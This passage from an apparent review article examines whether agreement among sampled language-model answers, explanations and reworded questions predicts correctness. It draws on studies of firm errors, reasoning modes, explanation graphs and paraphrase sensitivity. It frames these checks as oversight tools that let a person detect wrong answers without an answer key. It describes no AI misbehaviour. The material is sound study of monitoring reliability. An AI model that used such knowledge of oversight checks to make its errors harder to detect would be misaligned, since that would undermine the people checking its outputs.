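| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 78 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.3 | 81 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.0 | 77 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

At a temperature of 0.3, the larger Llama made almost no varying errors but nearly as many firm errors as the smaller one. A user who resampled its answers would see firm agreement on 98% of questions and learn very little about which answers were wrong.

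Raising the temperature makes agreement a harder test to pass. For Qwen, going from 0.3 to 1.0 turned a third of the firm errors into varying answers, while average accuracy hardly changed (82.6% and 82.3%). For the small Llama, the share of firm answers that were right rose from 73% to 86%, but only half of its answers were still firm. The larger Llama gave nearly the same results at every temperature, so a higher setting does not always help. All of these models answered with just an option letter, which left little room for variation.

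### Hard science questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed a much larger set of 265,000 samples. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course had drawn 50 samples per question, at a temperature of 1, from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

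Ding measured how well agreement predicted whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.20 and 0.59. It was higher on the AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. This fits the theory, since wrong answers can scatter over a thousand numbers on the AIME but often coincide on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options.

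GPT-4.1 had the weakest correlation on GPQA, at 0.20, even though its answers were the most consistent. Its agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of entries (an entry is one student's 50 samples of one question), and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In the same comparison, mini reached 0.8 in 62% of entries, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Mini was also slightly more accurate overall. Ding suggests, but did not test, that the later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. Asking mini to reason step by step reduced its error rate among high-agreement entries from 39% to 28%.

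Some of this agreement depended more on the layout of the question than on its content. Ding reran 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. A model that chooses an option for its content should still choose it most often when its letter changes. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orders on 56% of questions, and mini's on only 35%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. After shuffling, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although with so few questions the margins of error overlap. Fifty matching letters can therefore reflect a preference for a position. An overseer can check for this without an answer key by shuffling the options and resampling.

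The 48% figure calls for some caution because the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than mini (average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82), though both models answered 48% correctly. The rerun was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was also a worse guide to correctness. Some GPQA answer keys may also be wrong, so some firm correct answers may have been counted as errors.

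GPT-4.1 is also an old model and wasn't trained to reason at length before answering. Ding tested three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each and no control over the temperature. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, had an error rate of 20% at that level of agreement. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Opus. The samples are small, but in both families the most consistent model was not the most accurate. Models from both companies also shared some of the errors they made consistently.

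In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with taking a single sample, voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The models seldom answered the harmed questions correctly even with a single sample, so voting could not lower accuracy on them by much. Voting helped on fewer questions, but the gains could be much larger, up to 70 percentage points on a single question.

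Taking more samples can even lower average accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues in which majority-vote accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. According to *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), they attribute this to a mix of easy questions, on which more samples help, and hard ones, on which more samples hurt. Suppose a set of two-option questions is half easy, with 80% of samples correct, and half hard, with 45% correct. A single sample is right 62.5% of the time on average. A vote over 11 samples is right about 68% of the time, because accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly. A vote over 101 samples is right only about 58% of the time, because by then the vote is wrong on most of the hard questions.

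Agreement among a model's samples was a poor guide to which questions to vote on. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples agreed least, though Llama was barely better than guessing on this benchmark. Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepts the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise votes over 64. The rule used about a third fewer samples than always voting over 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points.

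Bahuguna also measured how probable Qwen's chosen option letter was when the model wrote it. The letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next best, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. The chain of thought had apparently settled the answer by then, so the variation between samples came from the chain of thought. The model's confidence in the final letter therefore didn't help decide which of two conflicting samples to believe.

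### Switching reasoning on and off

Many recent models get extra training to write long chains of thought before they answer. They are hard to compare with other models because they usually also differ in size and training data. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the model's parameters. He drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with the mode on and off, using versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

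His measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random from the samples, are identical. If a problem has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If two of eight sampled answers are right, four are "heavier" and two are "no difference", then n is 6 and the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or about 0.47. The index would be 1 if all six wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different.

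In all ten comparisons, the index was higher with reasoning on. The last two columns of the table give the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right. Each cell gives the figure for reasoning off first, then reasoning on.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
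| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

If the mode made no difference, ten rises out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Individually, four of the ten rises are small enough to be noise. The comparisons may also be biased, because the model made fewer errors with reasoning on, and the remaining errors were on harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only problems where the model made at least two errors in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems, and the index rose in the other nine. Position habits can't explain the difference either,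 because the model and the order of the options were the same in both modes.

If reasoning models' wrong answers coincide more, voting should help those models less, but it removed a similar or larger share of their errors. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed a quarter of single-sample errors both for four models with reasoning and for four without it (the two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and two Gemma models). Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points with reasoning, compared with 3.5 without, because the reasoning models already got about 95% of the problems right from a single sample. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

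Voting did no worse with reasoning on, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the distribution of errors matters. It matters only when most samples are wrong, since the right answer can then win the vote only if the wrong answers are scattered. Averaged over the ten comparisons, Qwen3 was mostly wrong on 14% of problems with reasoning on, down from 37% with it off. On the problems where a minority of samples were right, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. More concentrated errors would produce this difference, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance.

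Reasoning therefore leaves an overseer with fewer wrong answers, but those that remain are harder to detect from disagreement. On MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement for the 8B model was 0.95 with reasoning off and 0.92 with it on. On the other benchmarks combined, it was 0.87 and 0.81. The 32B model also had slightly lower scores with reasoning on, although the pattern did not hold on every benchmark. These results don't conflict with Ding's finding that step-by-step reasoning made mini's agreement more reliable, because Ding compared it with answering directly. Qwen3 still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem with its reasoning mode off, compared with 6,300 with it on.

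### Where agreement is informative

Agreement is most useful when wrong answers can vary widely, as they can when the answer is a number. It also helps if the model works through the question before answering, gets a fair share of such questions right, and runs at a high enough temperature for weak answers to vary. Agreement is much less useful when the wrong options are tempting or when the model gives nearly the same answer every time, whether it is right or wrong. With reasoning mode on, agreement among Qwen3's answers had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH-500, but only 0.74 to 0.77 on GPQA.

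Part of that gap is due to lucky answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to some questions and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, the share of questions it knows is K = (a − c)/(1 − c). No signal based on the model's own output can rank its lucky guesses above its unlucky ones, since they come from the same process. Althoubi shows that the highest possible AUROC is therefore

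$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly, where guessing gets 25%. On these assumptions, it knew the answers to 18% of all the questions, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Agreement scored 0.605, and the highest possible score was 0.735.

This ceiling matters when interpreting any AUROC for multiple-choice questions. A signal that identified every guess would give lucky right answers a low score, which would lower its AUROC even though those scores are what someone would want if they were checking whether the model understood the question. A low AUROC can therefore understate how well agreement detects luck. The ceiling doesn't explain the firm errors, which lower AUROC for a different reason.

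Agreement is also useful for deciding how many samples to draw. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule used 60% fewer samples than drawing all 50, with the same error rate. Stopping early doesn't add errors even when the consensus is wrong, because more samples would have led to the same wrong answer.

A score can rank answers well without helping to improve them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested a program on Qwen2.5-3B that compared each answer with the answers to three reworded prompts and drew a replacement if too few matched. The agreement score had an AUROC of 0.99. Even so, the program got the same result on every task as a single sample would have, while making more than four times as many calls to the model. A replacement helps only if it is right where the original was wrong, and a model that lacks the relevant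 knowledge will probably produce another wrong answer.

Sethi also tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the newest models in any of these experiments, on 60 problems from GSM8K, the benchmark on which PaLM got 56.5% in 2022. DeepSeek left only four errors to correct, so even a perfect check would have fallen short of the six corrections needed for a statistically significant benefit. This problem is worse with the strongest models of late 2026, because testing agreement on them requires questions that they often get wrong and that someone else can answer reliably.

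## Experiments that compare sampled explanations

Answer agreement doesn't take reasons into account, so ten samples with the answer "lighter" but conflicting reasons still count as agreeing. If right answers are often based on wrong reasons, comparing explanations might identify lucky answers that counting matching answers would not.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check chains of thought one step at a time. The chains came from ten models answering questions about passages in the prompt. Some questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and others came from logical reasoning exams. A step passed if the passages stated it or it followed from them. Typical failures were attaching a fact to the wrong person and confusing "if A, then B" with "if B, then A". Pham and colleagues call a failed step "unfaithful", meaning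 unfaithful to the passages, which is separate from whether an explanation describes what led the model to its answer.

Of the chains of thought with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The share was 51.6% for questions that required joining facts and 47.3% for logic questions. The share of right answers that come from flawed chains can be very different, because it also depends on how many chains are flawed. Suppose 60 out of 100 chains contain a failed step, and half of those end correctly, as do 34 of the 40 clean ones. Then 30 of the 64 right answers, or 47%, come from flawed chains. If only 10 chains are flawed, and 5 of them end correctly along with 77 of the 90 clean ones, the share is 6%. Pham and colleagues chose their 437 test chains from cases where three model judges disagreed, so flaws may be more or less common in ordinary use.

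In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), Song, Chakraborty and colleagues gave five models 300 school mathematics problems and 300 short deduction puzzles. Each problem appeared in short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false form. People then checked the reasoning and passed it only if every step was correct. Here are some of the results, as shares of all outputs.

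| Model and questions | Right answer | Right reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, mathematics, correct answer "true" | 98% | 57% |
| Gemma 7B, mathematics, correct answer "false" | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, puzzles, correct answer "true" | 16% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5, puzzles, correct answer "false" | 93% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, puzzles, correct answer "false" | 97% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics, multiple choice | 89% | 94% |

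In the first row, at least 41% of Gemma's outputs combined a right answer with wrong reasoning. Based on the second row, this may be because Gemma answered "true" to nearly everything. GPT-3.5 tended to answer "false" on the puzzles. GPT-4o's reasoning scored higher than its answers because it sometimes solved a multiple-choice problem correctly but didn't select an option.

Song and colleagues also report that correct guesses, meaning right answers with wrong reasoning, made up about 96% of Gemma's incorrect outputs on true-or-false questions. They count an output as incorrect if the answer, the reasoning or both are wrong, so the 96% is not a share of all outputs or of right answers. The figure is so high because a model that nearly always says "true" gives almost no wrong answers when "true" is correct, so nearly all of its incorrect outputs have only the reasoning wrong.

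A chain of thought can contain an error and still give a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 chains that contained an error but ended in the right answer. Eight of the errors were in reasoning that the model was only exploring or later repaired. Seven were in side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, about the effect of a mute on a violin's bridge, the answer was right only because the mute's added mass also lowers the quantity in question. Counting every chain with a wrong step as a failure, as both earlier studies did, therefore overstates how many right answers are lucky.

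Automatic counts of flawed steps can also be too low. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, two automatic checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues asked four models to find faulty steps with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Including the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

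### Weighing each explanation

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, proposed a confidence score that uses explanations as well as answers. The model first writes several explanations for a question. It then estimates, for each one, the probability ρ that the explanation follows from the question. Finally, it reads the question together with each explanation and gives a probability for every answer option. The score for an answer is the weighted average of these probabilities:

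$$\hat p(a\mid q)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\rho_n}{\sum_m \rho_m}\;p(a\mid q,e_n)$$

Here q is the question, a is the answer, and eₙ is the nth of N explanations. The weights should reduce the influence of an explanation such as "the answer is always (a)", which leads to a confident answer but doesn't follow from anything in the question.

An invented example with three explanations shows the calculation.

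| Explanation | Weight (ρ) | Chance of "lighter" after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Water molecules displace heavier ones | 0.9 | 95% |
| Vapour rises | 0.5 | 70% |
| Water has been added | 0.6 | 10% |

The score for "lighter" is (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.10) / 2.0, or 0.63. Ordinary answer agreement would be 0.67, since two of the three explanations lead to "lighter". If the model had given the third explanation, which is a bad one, a weight of 0.1, the score would have been 0.81. But the same model writes and judges the explanations, and a model that treats added water as making air heavier will probably judge that the third explanation follows.

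Becker and Soatto called the method "stable explanations" and tested it on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with five samples per question. On GPT-4-turbo, its average AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.801 for ordinary answer agreement, though results varied widely between subjects. On GPT-3.5, a version of the method that asked for step-by-step explanations scored 0.802, compared with 0.789 for agreement.

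| Questions | Answer agreement | Stable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.734 | 0.875 |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.794 | 0.948 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 0.830 | 0.818 |
| Law (MMLU) | 0.768 | 0.782 |
| Physics (MMLU) | 0.877 | 0.870 |

All of the average gain comes from the first two sets. The step-by-step version did much better on medicine (0.908) but worse than ordinary agreement on law (0.713).

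The large gain on TruthfulQA is interesting because answer agreement should fail on misconceptions. But a further experiment on GPT-3.5 casts doubt on whether the gain came from the quality of the explanations. When Becker and Soatto gave every explanation the same weight, the average AUROC was 0.805, almost the same as the full method's 0.811 in that comparison. When they kept the weights but counted each sample as a single vote instead of using its answer probabilities, the average was 0.767, lower than for ordinary agreement. The benefit therefore came mostly from replacing votes with probabilities. With five samples and four options, the most common answer can only have 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the votes, so many questions get the same confidence score, and probabilities can break these ties. The method also never compares one explanation with another, so its results cannot show that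 agreement between reasons adds anything to agreement between answers.

### Drawing explanations as graphs

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, on mathematics word problems and common-sense questions, correct answers tended to come with more certain explanations. The confidence that models stated in their own explanations was a poor measure of certainty because it was much too high. But correct answers also tend to agree more across samples, so the result doesn't show whether explanations add any information beyond that agreement.

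That work treated an explanation as a list of steps. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, instead turned each explanation into a graph, which can also represent branches. The model lists the smaller questions it needs to settle, answers each one, and then orders the answers by how they depend on each other. Each answer becomes a point in the graph, and each question becomes the link that leads to its answer.

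Here are three invented graphs for the humid-air question, all ending in "lighter":

1. What does a water molecule weigh? → "18 units" → What does it replace? → "lighter"
2. How heavy is one molecule of water? → "18, against nitrogen's 28" → Which molecules does it push out? → "lighter"
3. Does vapour rise? → "lighter"

To compare two graphs, a program finds the edits that turn one into the other with the lowest total penalty. A language model called BERT first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, which the program uses to measure how similar any two pieces are, with 1 for identical meaning. The penalty for swapping one piece for another is 1 minus their similarity. The penalty for deleting a piece is 1 minus its average similarity to the other pieces of the same kind in its own graph, so deleting a redundant step adds less than deleting a distinctive one.

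Suppose the middle answers in the first two graphs have a similarity of 0.9, and their two pairs of questions have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8. The distance between the graphs is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.4. The program turns the first graph into the third by swapping "What does it replace?" for "Does vapour rise?" (0.5) and deleting the other question (0.4) and the middle answer (0.5), for a distance of 1.4. Assume the distance between the second and third graphs is 1.6.

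Da and colleagues put all the distances in a table, including each graph's zero distance from itself, and use the table's variance as the uncertainty score. The three graphs above score 0.47. If the third had been another rewording of the first, with all the distances at 0.4, the score would have been 0.04. The score therefore reflects a difference in reasons even though the three answers are identical.

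However, the variance can mislead with more samples. If ten explanations are all different, with a distance of 1 between every pair, the variance is 0.09. If they instead form two groups of five, identical within each group and 1 apart between groups, the variance is 0.25. Ten unrelated explanations therefore score as more certain than two competing ones. The average distance would order the two cases correctly, at 0.9 and 0.5.

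Da and colleagues checked their score against how much each answer depended on the full chain of thought. A good score should fall as this dependence rises. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B and −0.35 for GPT-4o-mini, but +0.12 for Phi-4. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it ranged from −0.29 to +0.01. Because they didn't check the score against whether answers were right, these results don't show whether comparing graphs would help someone pick out wrong answers, with or without knowing how often the sampled answers agree.

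### Merging several explanations into one

Ling and colleagues used agreement between explanations to write a better one. Their method, CRAFT, samples five chains of thought and finds the words that recur across their steps. It deletes any step that shares unusually few of those words, turns the remaining steps into graphs, and merges the graphs, dropping links that too few chains support. The model then writes a new explanation and answer by following the merged graph. Ling and colleagues expected correct steps to recur across samples more often than mistakes, as Wang and colleagues had expected of answers.

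The method averaged 76.3% accuracy across two models (GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on two sets of logic problems and two of competition mathematics, compared with 67.7% for a vote over sampled answers. But when Ling and colleagues ran the same procedure on a single chain of thought, with no other chains to compare it to, it still averaged 73.9%. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement over voting therefore came from reorganising and rewriting the reasoning, and agreement between chains added the remaining 2.4 points. On one set of logic problems, GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better with one chain than with five.

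Ling and colleagues warn that the chains can agree on a wrong step. If most of the five chains contain it, the method will keep it and may delete the correct step as an outlier.

### Asking again from a finished explanation

Another approach tests whether an explanation supports its own answer. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, took a finished chain of thought, removed the answer, added the words "The final answer is", and let the model complete the sentence. In their illustration, a model's reasoning about 3(x − 2) = 24 correctly reaches x − 2 = 8 and then x = 10, but the model gives 8 as its answer. When it completes the added sentence from the same reasoning, it gives 10, which exposes the error.

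Across five mathematics benchmarks and six models, the second answer matched the first for 87.6% of correct chains of thought and 24.7% of incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues used questions with known answers to train a simple formula that combines the match and the probabilities of the words in the second answer into a score. The score's average AUROC was 0.834. It fell to 0.681 when they gave the model a chain of thought from another question, so the score depends on what the explanation contains.

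This study tested whether the new signal adds anything to answer agreement. With eight samples per question, agreement alone gave an AUROC of 0.878. Adding the second-answer score and the word probabilities from the original chain raised it to 0.916. Training on known answers doesn't explain the improvement, because a trained formula that used the votes and the original chain's probabilities reached only 0.871.

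The second-answer score also helped when all eight samples gave the same answer. This happened in 7,485 cases, and the answer was wrong in 243 of them (about 3%). Agreement has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these cases because it is the same for every answer, while the second-answer score had an AUROC of 0.839. The score could therefore help an overseer find self-consistent errors, at least in mathematics, where many errors are slips in the working. Yu and colleagues found mixed results outside mathematics.

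A misconception should be harder to catch this way, because reasoning that starts from "water has been added" leads to "heavier" every time. Even within mathematics, the 24.7% average hides failures. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, Qwen3-8B answered 30.7% correctly and repeated its answer 67.4% of the time. Even if it repeated every correct answer, it must also have repeated at least 53% of its wrong ones.

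Researchers can also interrupt the reasoning earlier, by cutting a chain of thought partway through and having the model finish it again. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that the model was more likely to reach its original answer again if that answer was correct. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar measure but reports that correct answers are not always more stable, because a model can settle on a wrong answer very early. The two findings are compatible because the first describes an average trend, which allows for the exceptions in the second. These exceptions matter most to an overseer because they are errors that the test does not detect.

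*FACT-E* (2026) uses a third variant, which asks the model many times whether a chain of thought is sufficient to reach the correct answer and averages its confidence when it answers yes. This score doesn't require the model to check the individual steps. A model could judge a flawed chain of thought sufficient every time because it makes the same mistake itself.

Sethi's agreement score ranked answers well but didn't improve them, and weighting votes by confidence hasn't improved them either. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. He also found that a high probability for the final answer was a sign that Qwen3-8B was right when its reasoning mode was off, but wrong when it was on. A formula that uses these probabilities therefore needs rechecking whenever the model or its settings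 change.

### Removing the answers

Most explanations state the answer they lead to, so a program that compares explanations may just be comparing answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests for this. The first replaces the final answer in every sample with the correct one, and the second deletes the steps that announce an answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and each sample keeps its original label of right or wrong, so a method that judges the reasoning should still be able to tell the right samples from the wrong ones.

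Zollicoffer and colleagues applied the tests to ten samples per question from five models. The AUROC for counting identical answers fell to 0.5 in the first test, as it must when all the answers are the same. RACE, a method that compares the reasoning in different samples as well as the answers, scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on GPQA Diamond with the answer steps removed, which is close to guessing. It remained more informative on MATH-500, where it scored between 0.64 and 0.76.

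They also built their own scorer, TRACT, which ignores the answer steps. It uses simple features of the text, such as whether hedging words become more frequent, how much the steps vary in length, and how many words the samples share at their midpoints and ends. It scored between 0.57 and 0.79 on GPQA Diamond and between 0.63 and 0.81 on MATH-500. A group of features that mostly measure shared words scored 0.68 on GPQA Diamond and 0.80 on MATH-500 by itself. Agreement between explanations therefore contains information about correctness, even without the sentence that announces the answer.

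Some of that information may still come from the answer. If a chain of thought ends with "60 − 35 = 25" and then "The answer is 25", deleting the second sentence leaves the 25 in the first. Two samples that reach the same result will then both end with that number, even if their earlier reasoning differs.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also combined TRACT with other methods. For each model, the best combination beat TRACT alone by 5 to 20 percentage points of AUROC, and methods that count or group answers were the most consistently useful additions. This shows that answer agreement adds information to agreement in wording, but not how much wording adds to answer agreement.

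### Same words, different logic

All of these methods need a way to decide whether two explanations give the same reason. The two correct chains in Wang and colleagues' cycling problem took different routes to the answer, so a strict comparison would count them as disagreeing even though both are sound. Extra detail causes the same problem. In an example from Da and colleagues, a model has to name the season in Canada given that it is summer in Australia. Some explanations also cover what causes the seasons, which is unnecessary for the answer but not wrong.

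Comparing wording can also fail in the opposite direction. Consider these two sentences:

- "Water molecules weigh less than the nitrogen molecules they displace."
- "Nitrogen molecules weigh less than the water molecules they displace."

The first sentence is true and the second is false, but they contain exactly the same words. A common measure of overlap divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Zollicoffer and colleagues and Ling and colleagues both use this measure. The two sentences score 1, the maximum. "Each H₂O takes the place of something heavier" gives the same reason as the first sentence but scores only 0.06 against it, because the only word they share is "the".

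Measures based on meaning should handle such cases better, but they haven't clearly done so. When Ling and colleagues replaced word overlap with such a measure, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points in some tests and fell by up to 3.8 in others. A model can also check whether one statement follows from another, which should catch the reversed sentence, but Becker and Soatto found that this check still let some illogical explanations through.

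Becker and Soatto, Yu and colleagues, and Zollicoffer and colleagues all count a sample as a success if its final answer is right, so a method's AUROC would fall if it correctly gave a low score to a right answer with a bad explanation. Their results therefore measure how well explanations predict right answers, and may understate how well they detect right answers reached by luck. Labels for individual steps, like those in GRACE, would allow a direct test of this.

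### Giving one model's explanation to another

An overseer might look for independent support by asking a second model. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, studied the case where the second model reads the first one's explanation. They used five models and 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model calculates a clinical value from a patient's notes. They took a chain of thought from one model, had another program delete any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted the rest where the other models would normally write their own reasoning.

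Agreement between pairs of models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. Accuracy rose much less, from an average of 32% when the models used their own reasoning to at most 40% when they used a shared explanation. Pairs could therefore agree on the right answer at most 40% of the time, so when agreement was 66%, they must have agreed on a wrong answer at least 26% of the time.

The effect on accuracy depended on which model produced the explanation. OpenThinker-7B went from 24% to 44% when it was given the reasoning of the larger GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B fell from 43% to 24% when it was given the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, because it followed bad explanations even on problems it could solve alone.

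These models are like the witnesses in Bovens and Hartmann's example who have conferred before testifying. Their agreement shows that the explanation leads readers to the same conclusion, which is useful to know but is weak evidence that the conclusion is true. An overseer who wants a second opinion should get the second model's answer before showing it the first model's reasons.

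## Experiments that reword the question

Resampling repeats a question word for word, so it can't reveal whether an answer depends on those words. A model might have memorised "lighter" as the reply to one common phrasing of the humid-air question and still answer "heavier" to another. Ten answers sampled for either phrasing would all agree. Ding's experiment with shuffled options showed that answers similarly depended on the position of the options.

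### Variation within and between wordings

If a researcher draws several samples for each of several paraphrases, the variation in the answers splits into two parts. Score each answer 1 for "lighter" and 0 for anything else. Let pᵢ be the share of "lighter" under the ith wording and p̄ the average of these shares. The law of total variance then gives

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)+\text{variance of }p_i$$

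The left side is the total variation. On the right, the first term is the variation within a wording and the second is the variation between wordings. Here are four invented models, each answering four wordings of the question.

| Share of "lighter" under each wording | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
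| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models all answer "lighter" half the time. The first is undecided under every wording, and resampling would reveal this. The third always gives the same answer to a given wording, but its answer changes with the wording, so it is probably responding to particular phrases. The last makes a self-consistent error, and rewording is no better than resampling at exposing it.

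*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this split to free-text answers by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It divides the between-wording part by the total to get a "prompt sensitivity ratio", which would be 0, 0.64 and 1 for the first three models. For the fourth, the ratio would be zero divided by zero, but a small correction in the formula makes it 0.5. The ratio therefore means little unless it is reported with the total.

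Separating the two parts requires more than one sample per wording. With a single sample, every share is 0% or 100%, so the undecided model looks like the one that depends on the wording. The variation from sampling can be large. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variation in a fluency score to repeated sampling and only 4% to the choice of prompt.

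Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, avoided this problem when they tested 25 models as judges that grade other texts. They gave a judge each of 880 items twice in each of two wordings, then compared its agreement across wordings with its agreement on identical prompts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four grading tasks, and did so most when the judge rated a summary's coherence from one to five. The comparison doesn't work for a judge that often contradicts itself on identical prompts, because its agreement is already too low to fall much further, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 0.90.

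### How often the answer changes

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models at a temperature of zero, so that a model's answers to the same wording would hardly vary. It labelled each answer correct, incorrect or (for factual questions) not attempted. It then compared the label for the original wording with the most common label across all wordings.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority of wordings | Questions whose label differed |
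|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% |

Rewording a question barely changes accuracy because about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. An overseer who sees two conflicting answers to the same question can tell, without an answer key, that at least one of them is wrong.

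Models that have memorised benchmark questions should do better on the original wording, but memorisation can't explain why a model gets a question right only after somebody rewords it. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored higher on the original wording than their average over all wordings, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, however, five of the 13 did better on average across the wordings than on the original. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) also found changes in both directions, although its two small models lost 6 to 10 points overall on school science questions.

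### Faulty paraphrases

A paraphrase that changes the question's meaning makes a model that answers correctly look inconsistent. If someone rewords the humid-air question and leaves out "at the same temperature and pressure", a model that switches from "lighter" to "it depends" is right both times. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of the answers. The benchmark counted judges as inconsistent when they correctly changed their answers.

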